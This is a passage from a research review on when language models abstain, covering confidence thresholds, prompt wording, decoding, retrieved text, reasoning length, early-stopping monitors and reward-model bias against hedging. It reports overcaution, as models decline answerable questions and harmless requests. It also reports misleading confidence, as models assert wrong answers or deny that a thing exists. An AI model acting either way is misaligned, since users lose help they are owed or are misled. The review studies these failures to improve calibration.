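GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence mattered about as much as the instruction. Adding confidence to a statistical model that used only T raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. According to the fitted rule, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when T equalled 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, which is 46% at 80% confidence and about 10% at 60% confidence. If it had followed the instruction exactly, this would have happened when T equalled its confidence.

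Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so none of those abstentions followed the instruction. At 80% confidence, the threshold at which the other models were equally likely to answer or abstain was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came closest to the correct 80% on average, but its shift from answering to abstaining was the most gradual, at 39 points. Its fitted curve implies that at 80% confidence and an instructed threshold of 50%, it would still abstain about a third of the time.

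With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. So Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but because they chose the prompt for its effect, the result is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

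Some of GPT-4o's apparent caution may also be a readiness to ask for help, since an oracle that is always right and carries no penalty is worth consulting at any level of confidence. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports this readiness in seven open models tested on 2,291 four-option questions. All seven asked for help more often when they were less confident. But at the highest penalty for asking, where even a correct expert answer earned fewer points than a wrong answer of the model's own, the models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of requests by less than six percentage points in either direction.

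### Reported confidence and token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence as well as the probabilities read from the logits. They showed each model its own Phase 1 answer in a new prompt and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. Even so, they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models after controlling for the probabilities. For GPT-4o, adding them to the probabilities and the other predictors raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

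Gemma's hidden states just before it answered in Phase 1 helped predict its later abstentions even after accounting for both confidence measures, although Phase 1 gave it no option to abstain. What this extra information represents is unknown. It did not come from hidden knowledge of which answers were right, since a probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction once both confidence measures were included.

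A signal that barely tracks correctness but helps predict abstention may not be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this idea on eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

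That gap alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold, its confidence will predict abstention better than correctness even if it is only an estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could explain, in the four models that answered without reasoning. The remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with only 0.49, which is no better than chance. On this reading, verbal confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

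The rating and the decision may agree simply because both come from a new prompt that shows the model its own answer, whereas the token probability comes from the moment of answering. The argument is also weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, which makes the probability of the final answer token less informative about the evidence.

The follow-up removes several doubts about the four-phase study. The gap persisted under a neutral prompt that didn't urge caution, and in reasoning models on free-form questions. Kumaran also built new steering vectors for Gemma 4 31B from hidden states recorded before any mention of abstaining, which avoids the circularity in Phase 3. One vector captured what was specific to verbal confidence and another what was specific to the token probabilities, and each changed abstention on its own. In the same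 model, the decision to keep the answer or abstain was largely settled before the prompt raised that choice. A probe on the hidden states right after the answer predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right.

### When the stakes rise and the answers don't change

Outside this kind of set-up, confidence may not govern whether a model answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, a point for each right answer and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for each wrong one. The abstention rate and the stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, much as Mohamadi and colleagues had found. Telling the models to use their stated confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. However, the prompt also asked for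 "your best answer in your own words", which encouraged answering, whereas the Phase 2 prompt encouraged caution.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale that divides points by one plus the penalty. They take such gains as evidence that models have useful confidence but fail to act on it. But a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence, and GPT-5-nano's average was 51%, so the threshold made it abstain on nearly everything, and abstaining scores zero. All ten models still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The result shows that the models failed to adjust to the penalty, but not that their stated confidence could identify the right answers.

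You et al. gave eight models trivia questions that they could answer themselves or pass to a stronger model at a stated cost. An outside rule based on each model's confidence in the particular question earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the model's own choices. A rule that used only the model's average accuracy, which was the same for every question, earned at least as much. The gain in that task therefore came entirely from weighing the costs properly, not from knowing which questions were hard.

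Arithmetic seems to be part of the difficulty. In a separate test with plain numbers, the seven models tested by You and colleagues could nearly always say which of two numbers was larger. But when they had to work out from an accuracy and a penalty which action would score more, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When they were given both expected scores, this rose to 83.4% to 99.7%. A model told only that the penalty is 10 points has to do a similar calculation to find how confident it must be to answer, whereas the Phase 4 prompt stated that threshold as a percentage.

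Stating the threshold as a percentage did not make the small open models that Moon tested follow it reliably. In the ten versions that allowed the comparison, the answer rate was only six percentage points higher when a model's stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. In the worst case, 40% of a version's questions received decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify, such as an abstention at a threshold of 50% and an answer at 75%. These models are far smaller than DeepSeek 671B, so size may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' unresponsive group included DeepSeek-V3.2, a later member of the family that came closest to following the instructed threshold in Phase 4. Those two tests also differed in question form and prompt wording.

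## How prompts, context and decoding move the boundary

The prompt, the supplied text and the decoding method can greatly change how often a model abstains, even though its weights stay fixed after training. Some of these changes only move the threshold for answering, so the model gives fewer unsupported answers but more false abstentions, or the reverse. Others improve the confidence signal.

### Temperature and first words

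Suppose that after a question the token "I" (as in "I don't know") has a probability of 0.40 and five candidate answers have 0.12 each. With greedy decoding, the model picks "I" and abstains every time, although the answers have a combined probability of 0.60. With sampling at temperature 1, it answers 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for abstaining and 5 × 0.0144 = 0.072 for the answers, so the model answers in 0.072/0.232, or 31%, of runs. At a temperature of 2, it answers in 73%.

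If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.35 and "I", which would begin an abstention, has 0.30, greedy decoding always gives the answer. It would do so even if "Unfortunately" had another 0.30 and abstaining were more likely overall, because it compares single tokens.

Decoding settings don't change the model's confidence. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common software for running models reports probabilities from the unscaled logits, whatever the sampling temperature. A researcher who uses these probabilities to measure confidence would therefore get the same value at every temperature, given the same preceding text.

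The first words of a response steer the rest, so developers can also influence whether a model asserts an answer by prefilling, which means writing the start of the response for the model to continue. Researchers have done the same with small models.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have more chances to change their answer, but temperature seems to matter little for them. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, varied temperature from 0 to 2 on logic problems that offered "Unknown" as a choice, and abstention rose by at most 7.4 percentage points. A small effect is expected if models usually prefer one token strongly, since a 99% to 1% split between two tokens at temperature 1 only narrows to 91% to 9% at temperature 2.

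A model that abstains on a question sometimes answers it when run again. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for errors, then asked it the same logic puzzle again whenever it abstained. New samples produced different working, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Ling and colleagues, by contrast, found that 66% of the questions that had drawn an abstention drew one again in all three new runs.

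### Permission, penalties and answer formats

Moon compared several wordings on the same 500 trivia questions. The table gives the average abstention rate for 12 versions of small open models.

| Prompt | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No scoring rule | 4% |
| No scoring rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
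| The same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| The rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Since asking for brevity lowered abstention, the "I abstain" line probably works by naming the option rather than by shortening the reply. With that line and the 75% threshold, the models answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. The line therefore left mostly questions that the models were good at, as a higher threshold on a useful signal would. However, correct answers fell from about 47% of all questions to 8%.

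A formatting instruction can cancel caution a model learned in training. Moon fine-tuned one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered 93% to 94%. A request for brevity carries no information about the answer, so it most likely changed the model's own threshold for answering or how the model expresses its preference.

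Stated penalties move the threshold less, and sometimes not at all. In the penalty experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, 1,273 medical questions included "I don't know" as a fifth option. No model abstained in any of the roughly 70,000 responses, whatever the penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On harder graduate-level science questions, a penalty of 100 raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-Chat's from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are far too small, because under that penalty a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident, and no model's accuracy on these questions was above 74%.

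Adding an answer option had a much larger effect in Ling and colleagues' main experiment. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 problems in which the models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. When "Unknown" was a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. A random word in its place had almost as large an effect, and one model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". On four-choice questions, abstention rates were at most 7.4% when "Unknown" was added.

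Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the form of abstention and deny knowing answers that they can give. Their evidence is that the models got about 66% right when they reran the problems on which they had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, a score of 66% means that it knew the answer in about 32% of the cases where it had abstained and guessed in the rest (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66).

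These responses may not be abstentions. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't settle the question, which is a claim about the problem and, here, a wrong one. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their choice, the models cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Low confidence alone can't explain the pattern either. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of one true/false set, where it had scored 61.9% without the option, but on only 5.6% of a four-choice reasoning test where it had scored 50.6%. The extra choice probably changed how the model interpreted the true/false question, as well as how likely it was to answer.

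### Retrieved text

Many systems search a collection of documents and place the best matches in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the supplied text sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be drawn from it. Text can be relevant without being sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what the error means and why it occurs is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

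Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether a text was sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched those of human experts in 93% of 115 test cases. They found that models abstained less when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. The researchers describe this as a loss of the ability to abstain, perhaps because any added text raises a model's confidence. But much of the fall may have been appropriate. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the documents were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions.

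The cases with insufficient text are better evidence of a problem. In the 52 human-labelled cases of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 40.4% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered wrongly 10.2% of the time with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because questions are probably harder than average when a search doesn't find enough text to answer them.

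*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect by asking the same unanswerable questions with and without documents. It uses the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 300 questions about things added later and 700 that the old pages can answer. One of the 300 asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

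Across 27 models, some tested both with and without written reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% with five passages. In 33 of the 40 configurations, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. Raising or lowering the threshold could not produce both changes, so the passages must have improved the signal. In the horse armor case, for example, a list that omits copper makes the gap in the evidence visible.

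Letting the models request up to two more rounds of passages undid part of the gain. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't show whether the drop came from searching again or from having more text. Correct abstention also fell when a single search returned twice as many passages, and when two common refinements, rewriting the query and reordering the results, were added.

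Models decline to answer more often when the prompt contains irrelevant text than when it contains text that is close to the question but doesn't answer it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the supporting passage and everything from its topic family, then filled the prompt with ten other passages. Models declined to answer 95.0% of the time when those passages were random, but only 73.8% to 76.8% of the time when they came from three standard search methods, which returned passages closer to the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that abstention was near-perfect when the documents contained only signs that a question was unanswerable, such as contradictions or statements of uncertainty. Abstention dropped sharply when text that seemed to support an answer dominated. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved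 for unanswerable questions contained signs that the question was unanswerable.

Abstaining is even harder when the context contains a planted error. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer and told three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) to abstain when appropriate. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing but answered 41.6% of the questions whose passages were misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Such a passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it contains a plausible answer, so a model that checks only for sufficiency would have no reason to abstain. A separate check for conflicts cut the answer rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

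Models can also abstain when the text contains enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of such questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 21.3%. Models can also abstain too little, but making them abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that strong models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient text, partly from memory and partly by guessing. They instead used both the model's own confidence and a label for whether the text was sufficient to predict errors, and abstained when the predicted risk was too high. With the same share of questions answered, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's answers by more than 10 points at best on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On another question set, it did no better than confidence alone.

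### Pressure from the conversation

Asking GPT-5-mini for a best guess, the mildest form of pressure to answer, ended nearly all of its abstentions on SimpleQA. Stronger pressure doesn't always reduce abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on claims with neutral or partial evidence, after either the assistant had confidently stated an answer or the user had insisted on one.

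With neutral evidence, the confident assistant turn lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. This resembles prefilling, since the model continues from a commitment already attributed to it. An insistent user instead raised the abstention rate of gpt-oss by 41.3 points and that of Qwen3.5 by 21.1. Gemma's rate hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

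The experiment does not establish that insistence makes models cautious, because the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as an abstention. The speaker and the wording also changed together. Neither turn gave the model new evidence, but the experiment did not measure whether its confidence changed anyway.

### When more reasoning leads to an answer

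Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice missing information and to invent it. AbstentionBench found models inventing context that the question lacked. Thakur and colleagues compared 13 models with written reasoning on and off. When the models had no documents, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in eight models, and no model had a significant rise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct abstention fell from 45.0% to 6.7%.

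The lost abstentions mostly became denials that the thing in question existed. With reasoning on, and even with passages supplied, Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. It had inferred that the item did not exist because its sources did not mention it. Scoring such denials is a judgement call, and the finding about reasoning changes if they count as abstentions. They are better counted as commitments, since a user would come away with a false belief about the game. When the models had documents, the effect of reasoning was mixed. Correct abstention rose from 35.0% to 63.4% in Qwen3 8B but fell from 83.3% to 65.0% in Gemma 4 31B.

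The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a model's answers at low and high reasoning effort. Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort. After further training on when to abstain, the figure was 12%.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model expresses uncertainty and then answers anyway, another program can act on that uncertainty. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that counts expressions of uncertainty as the model writes. To find these expressions, they collected 800 pieces of reasoning on school mathematics problems, half of them made unanswerable by removing information. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds and kept 102 phrases that helped separate them, such as "impossible to determine".

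The program must also know how often a model uses these phrases on sound problems, where some doubt is normal. Xie and colleagues therefore ran each model on answerable problems and measured the average gap between phrases, μ, and the standard deviation of the gaps, σ. On a new problem, the program checks the count every 250 tokens. If N phrases have appeared after t tokens, it computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

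Z is the excess over the expected count, divided by the variation expected by chance. Suppose μ and σ are both 100 tokens. After 1,000 tokens the expected count is 10 and the denominator is √10, or about 3.2, so 19 phrases give Z ≈ 2.8. With a 5% limit on false stops spread over ten checks, the program stops the model when Z exceeds about 2.57, which in this example happens at 19 phrases but not at 18.

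This rule assumes the gaps are independent, which is only approximately true for text. A second rule avoids that assumption by using the highest density of doubt phrases that each sound problem reached at any check. It sets the limit so that about 5% of those problems exceeded it. With 99 sound problems, the limit is the 95th value in ascending order. The chance of wrongly stopping on a new sound problem is then at most 5%, if the new problem comes from the same kind of source.

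Xie and colleagues set the limits on one collection of school problems, then tested those limits on four benchmarks with 12 reasoning models. The table compares the stopping rules with the models' own abstentions on faulty problems. The prompt in the third column told the models to answer only if confident. The last two columns give the share of faulty problems stopped and the share of sound problems stopped.

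| Benchmark | Abstained, no help | Abstained, with prompt | Stopped by gap rule | Stopped by density rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 5.4% | 69.8% / 3.8% | 70.9% / 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 10.1% | 46.8% / 2.9% | 48.7% / 5.5% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 0.5% | 71.2% / 1.1% | 73.4% / 3.2% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.5% | 12.2% | 66.4% / 0.8% | 75.3% / 2.6% |

The rules also cut the number of tokens the models used on faulty problems by 38% to 70%. The program detects doubt that the model has already expressed and applies an external threshold, after which a developer can have the system abstain or ask for the missing information. It can succeed where the prompt fails because it does not have to change the model's confidence.

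The method depends on the model expressing doubt in its output, and on the reasoning running long enough to be checked. Many responses on UMWP ended before 250 tokens, which explains the lower detection rate there. The phrase list also comes from problems with missing information, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on obscure facts, where a model may give a false birthday without any sign of doubt. For missing premises, the phrase list was more dependable than a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states. The probe caught more of the faulty problems on MiP and MMLU, about 95%, but also stopped around 40% of the sound ones.

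## Whether raters and reward models penalise uncertainty

Preference training may teach a model to answer when it should abstain. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, states without qualification that human raters penalise responses that say "I don't know", so training favours confident fluency over restraint. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks when a package will arrive, and the model, which has no access to shipping records, replies "3-5 business days". DeVilling's argument is philosophical, so the claim still needs evidence that raters mark abstentions down, that reward models learn this from them, and that the trained model abstains less as a result.

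### From a preference to the odds of abstaining

A reward model gives each response a score, R, and developers train it on pairs in which a rater chose one response over another. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss:

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a rater picks the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. If raters pick the plain version of an answer over a hedged version 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the plain version scores 1 point higher.

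Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely while keeping the model close to its starting point. A setting called β controls how close. In the ideal case, the odds of response 1 over response 2 change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((R₁ − R₂)/β)

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for an abstention. Suppose it also deducts 1 point for any expression of doubt, whether or not the answer is right.

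| Response | Score without the deduction | Score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 2 | 2 |
| Right, hedged | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the model abstains on a question half the time and otherwise gives a plain wrong answer, and β is 0.5. Without the deduction, abstaining scores 0.5 more than the wrong answer, so the odds of abstaining rise from 1 to e^(0.5/0.5), or 2.7, and the model abstains 73% of the time. With the deduction, abstaining scores 0.5 less, so the odds fall to 0.37 and the model abstains 27% of the time.

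If the reward model scores abstentions the way it scores hedges, the deduction also changes when abstaining is worthwhile. A plain answer with probability p of being right scores 2p on average. Without the deduction, that is more than an abstention scores only if p is above 25%. With the deduction, answering always scores more, however small p is, even though the model has no more information about its answers than before.

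### What people prefer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence that raters dislike a missing answer. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs, and another rated the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. But the tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which a model can nearly always attempt, so a refusal was a failure to do the task rather than an admission of ignorance.

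Raters may penalise factual errors so little because they miss them. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either with authority or with caution and uncertainty, then compared crowdworkers' error judgements with their own checks of a sample of the outputs. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive text. They also judged the cautious outputs to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious outputs contained fewer. Similarly, a rater who can't check a stranger's birthday can't tell that an abstention is better than a wrong date.

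Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared wrong answers with refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then wrong ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the reported figures imply about 3.0 for wrong answers. Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when participants saw two refusals. When they saw four, the rise to 1.4 was not statistically significant.

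Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction, not choices between responses for training. Every question had a known answer, so a refusal was never the best response available. Participants also lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer.

People make good use of an assistant's hedges when they are penalised for errors. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an imaginary assistant. Players gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking the answer up. In one version, the assistant hedged its wrong answers and stated its right ones emphatically. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and almost none of the hedged ones. A rater who compares two finished responses has no such stake in whether a hedge was justified.

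The preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined showed a small bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones across four datasets. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. These counts don't control for content, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers.

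Raters also disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists refusals among the common subjects of disagreement, whether the model refuses for safety or because its capabilities are limited. If raters split evenly between an abstention and a guess, the loss above pushes the two scores together, and the reward model does not learn to penalise abstention.

### Reward models and hedged answers

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested had a much larger bias than its training data. They had it score replies to "What is the capital of X?" that consisted only of opening words, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did. However, the openings contained no answer, so they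 were unlike the full responses in the reward model's training data.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on complete answers. For questions from four benchmarks, it compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sound reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

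All five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones overall. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, scored the hedged version higher in only 2.4% of cases on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

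The bias was strong enough to make the models choose wrong answers over right ones. When only the right answer carried a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by between 9.4 and 30.6 points for individual models. The smallest fall was in the older model that Zhou and colleagues tested. That model may have had less accuracy to lose, since it picked the right answer only 49.5% of the time in a separate test on school mathematics. The larger falls in the newer models show that the bias has persisted as reward models have improved.

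The penalty also hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer above the wrong one, it preferred the plain version of the right answer in 99.7% of cases. When it ranked them the wrong way round, so that doubt would have been appropriate, it preferred the plain version in 98.6%. This is close to the flat deduction in the numerical example.

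Fein and colleagues could remove most of the bias without retraining. They built a hedging direction, p, in the way that Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vectors, here from hedged and plain answers, and scaled it to length 1. For each new response with hidden state h, they computed

h − (p · h)p

This deletes the part of h that lies along p, so the reward can no longer depend on it. The loss of accuracy from hedging almost disappeared, and the remaining changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version on MMLU in 65.4% of the cases it had ranked correctly but only 33.7% of those it had ranked wrongly. The model therefore already had some information about when doubt was appropriate, which the bias had hidden.

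Developers often replace human raters with language models, which can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the judges tested were biased against expressions of confidence or doubt, and more strongly against doubt. Developers can instruct judges to favour well-placed doubt instead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) prompts an AI judge to assess whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, with the top rating for responses that state precisely where they may be mistaken.

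### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. Leng and colleagues cite the report among studies that found overconfidence after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and suggest that training may have sharpened the output probabilities. If training multiplied the logits by 4, for example, 60% confidence in one of two answers would become about 84%. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to correct a distortion of about this size.

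The GPT-4 result doesn't show that penalising uncertainty caused the change. By the odds formula, training raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer, so it could sharpen the probabilities even if no response contained a hedge.

Leng and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in the reward models. They took two copies of the same response and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the response.

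They then proposed two corrections for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training a model against a reward. In the first, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on responses that raters had chosen and low stated confidence on those that raters had rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

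Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If m is 1, a good response with r = 3 receives a reward of 4.6 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. A poor response with r = −1 receives −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%, so the model gets a higher reward for admitting doubt when its response is poor.

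Neither correction involves checking the answer against the facts. A fluent wrong answer that scores above average still gets a higher reward with high stated confidence, which is a serious limitation if raters miss errors in assertive text.

The corrections improved calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in Llama3-8B. It was 17.3 points with ordinary PPO, 12.1 with the first correction and 4.6 with the second, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. But the model's stated confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, which measures this, was 0.58 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with the first correction and 0.58 with the second.

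Leng and colleagues also conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. Calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with written working, it fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points, mainly because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average stated confidence barely changed, from 98.5% before PPO to 99.6% afterwards.

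### Does the bias reduce abstention?

Leng, Fein and their colleagues tested hedged answers but not abstentions. A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" may score "I don't know" even lower, because it is less useful, or higher, because it contains no error. If the deduction in the numerical example applied only to hedged answers, an abstention would beat a hedged wrong answer by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, and the same bias would push the model from hedging towards abstaining.

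A bias in a reward model doesn't establish how a model trained with it will behave, and Fein and colleagues did not test whether models learn the bias during training. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models. The versions before preference training used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version after it did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. Both results concern the wording of responses, and comparisons between released models can't separate the effect of preference data from the effects of other changes.

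Some models trained on preferences decline too often. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes two cases in which a model trained against an ordinary reward model refused harmless requests, although these may have been safety refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Developers can also teach abstention separately, by fine-tuning on examples of declining to answer, as Wen and colleagues describe, so a finished model's behaviour reflects both kinds of training.

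Experiments that change the preference data are more informative, and they show that the data can encourage or discourage expressions of uncertainty. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen responses averaged 6.05 hedges and the rejected ones 4.43. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. For models that read images, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that training on an AI judge's preferences increased hedging, while *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used preference training to reduce false abstention.

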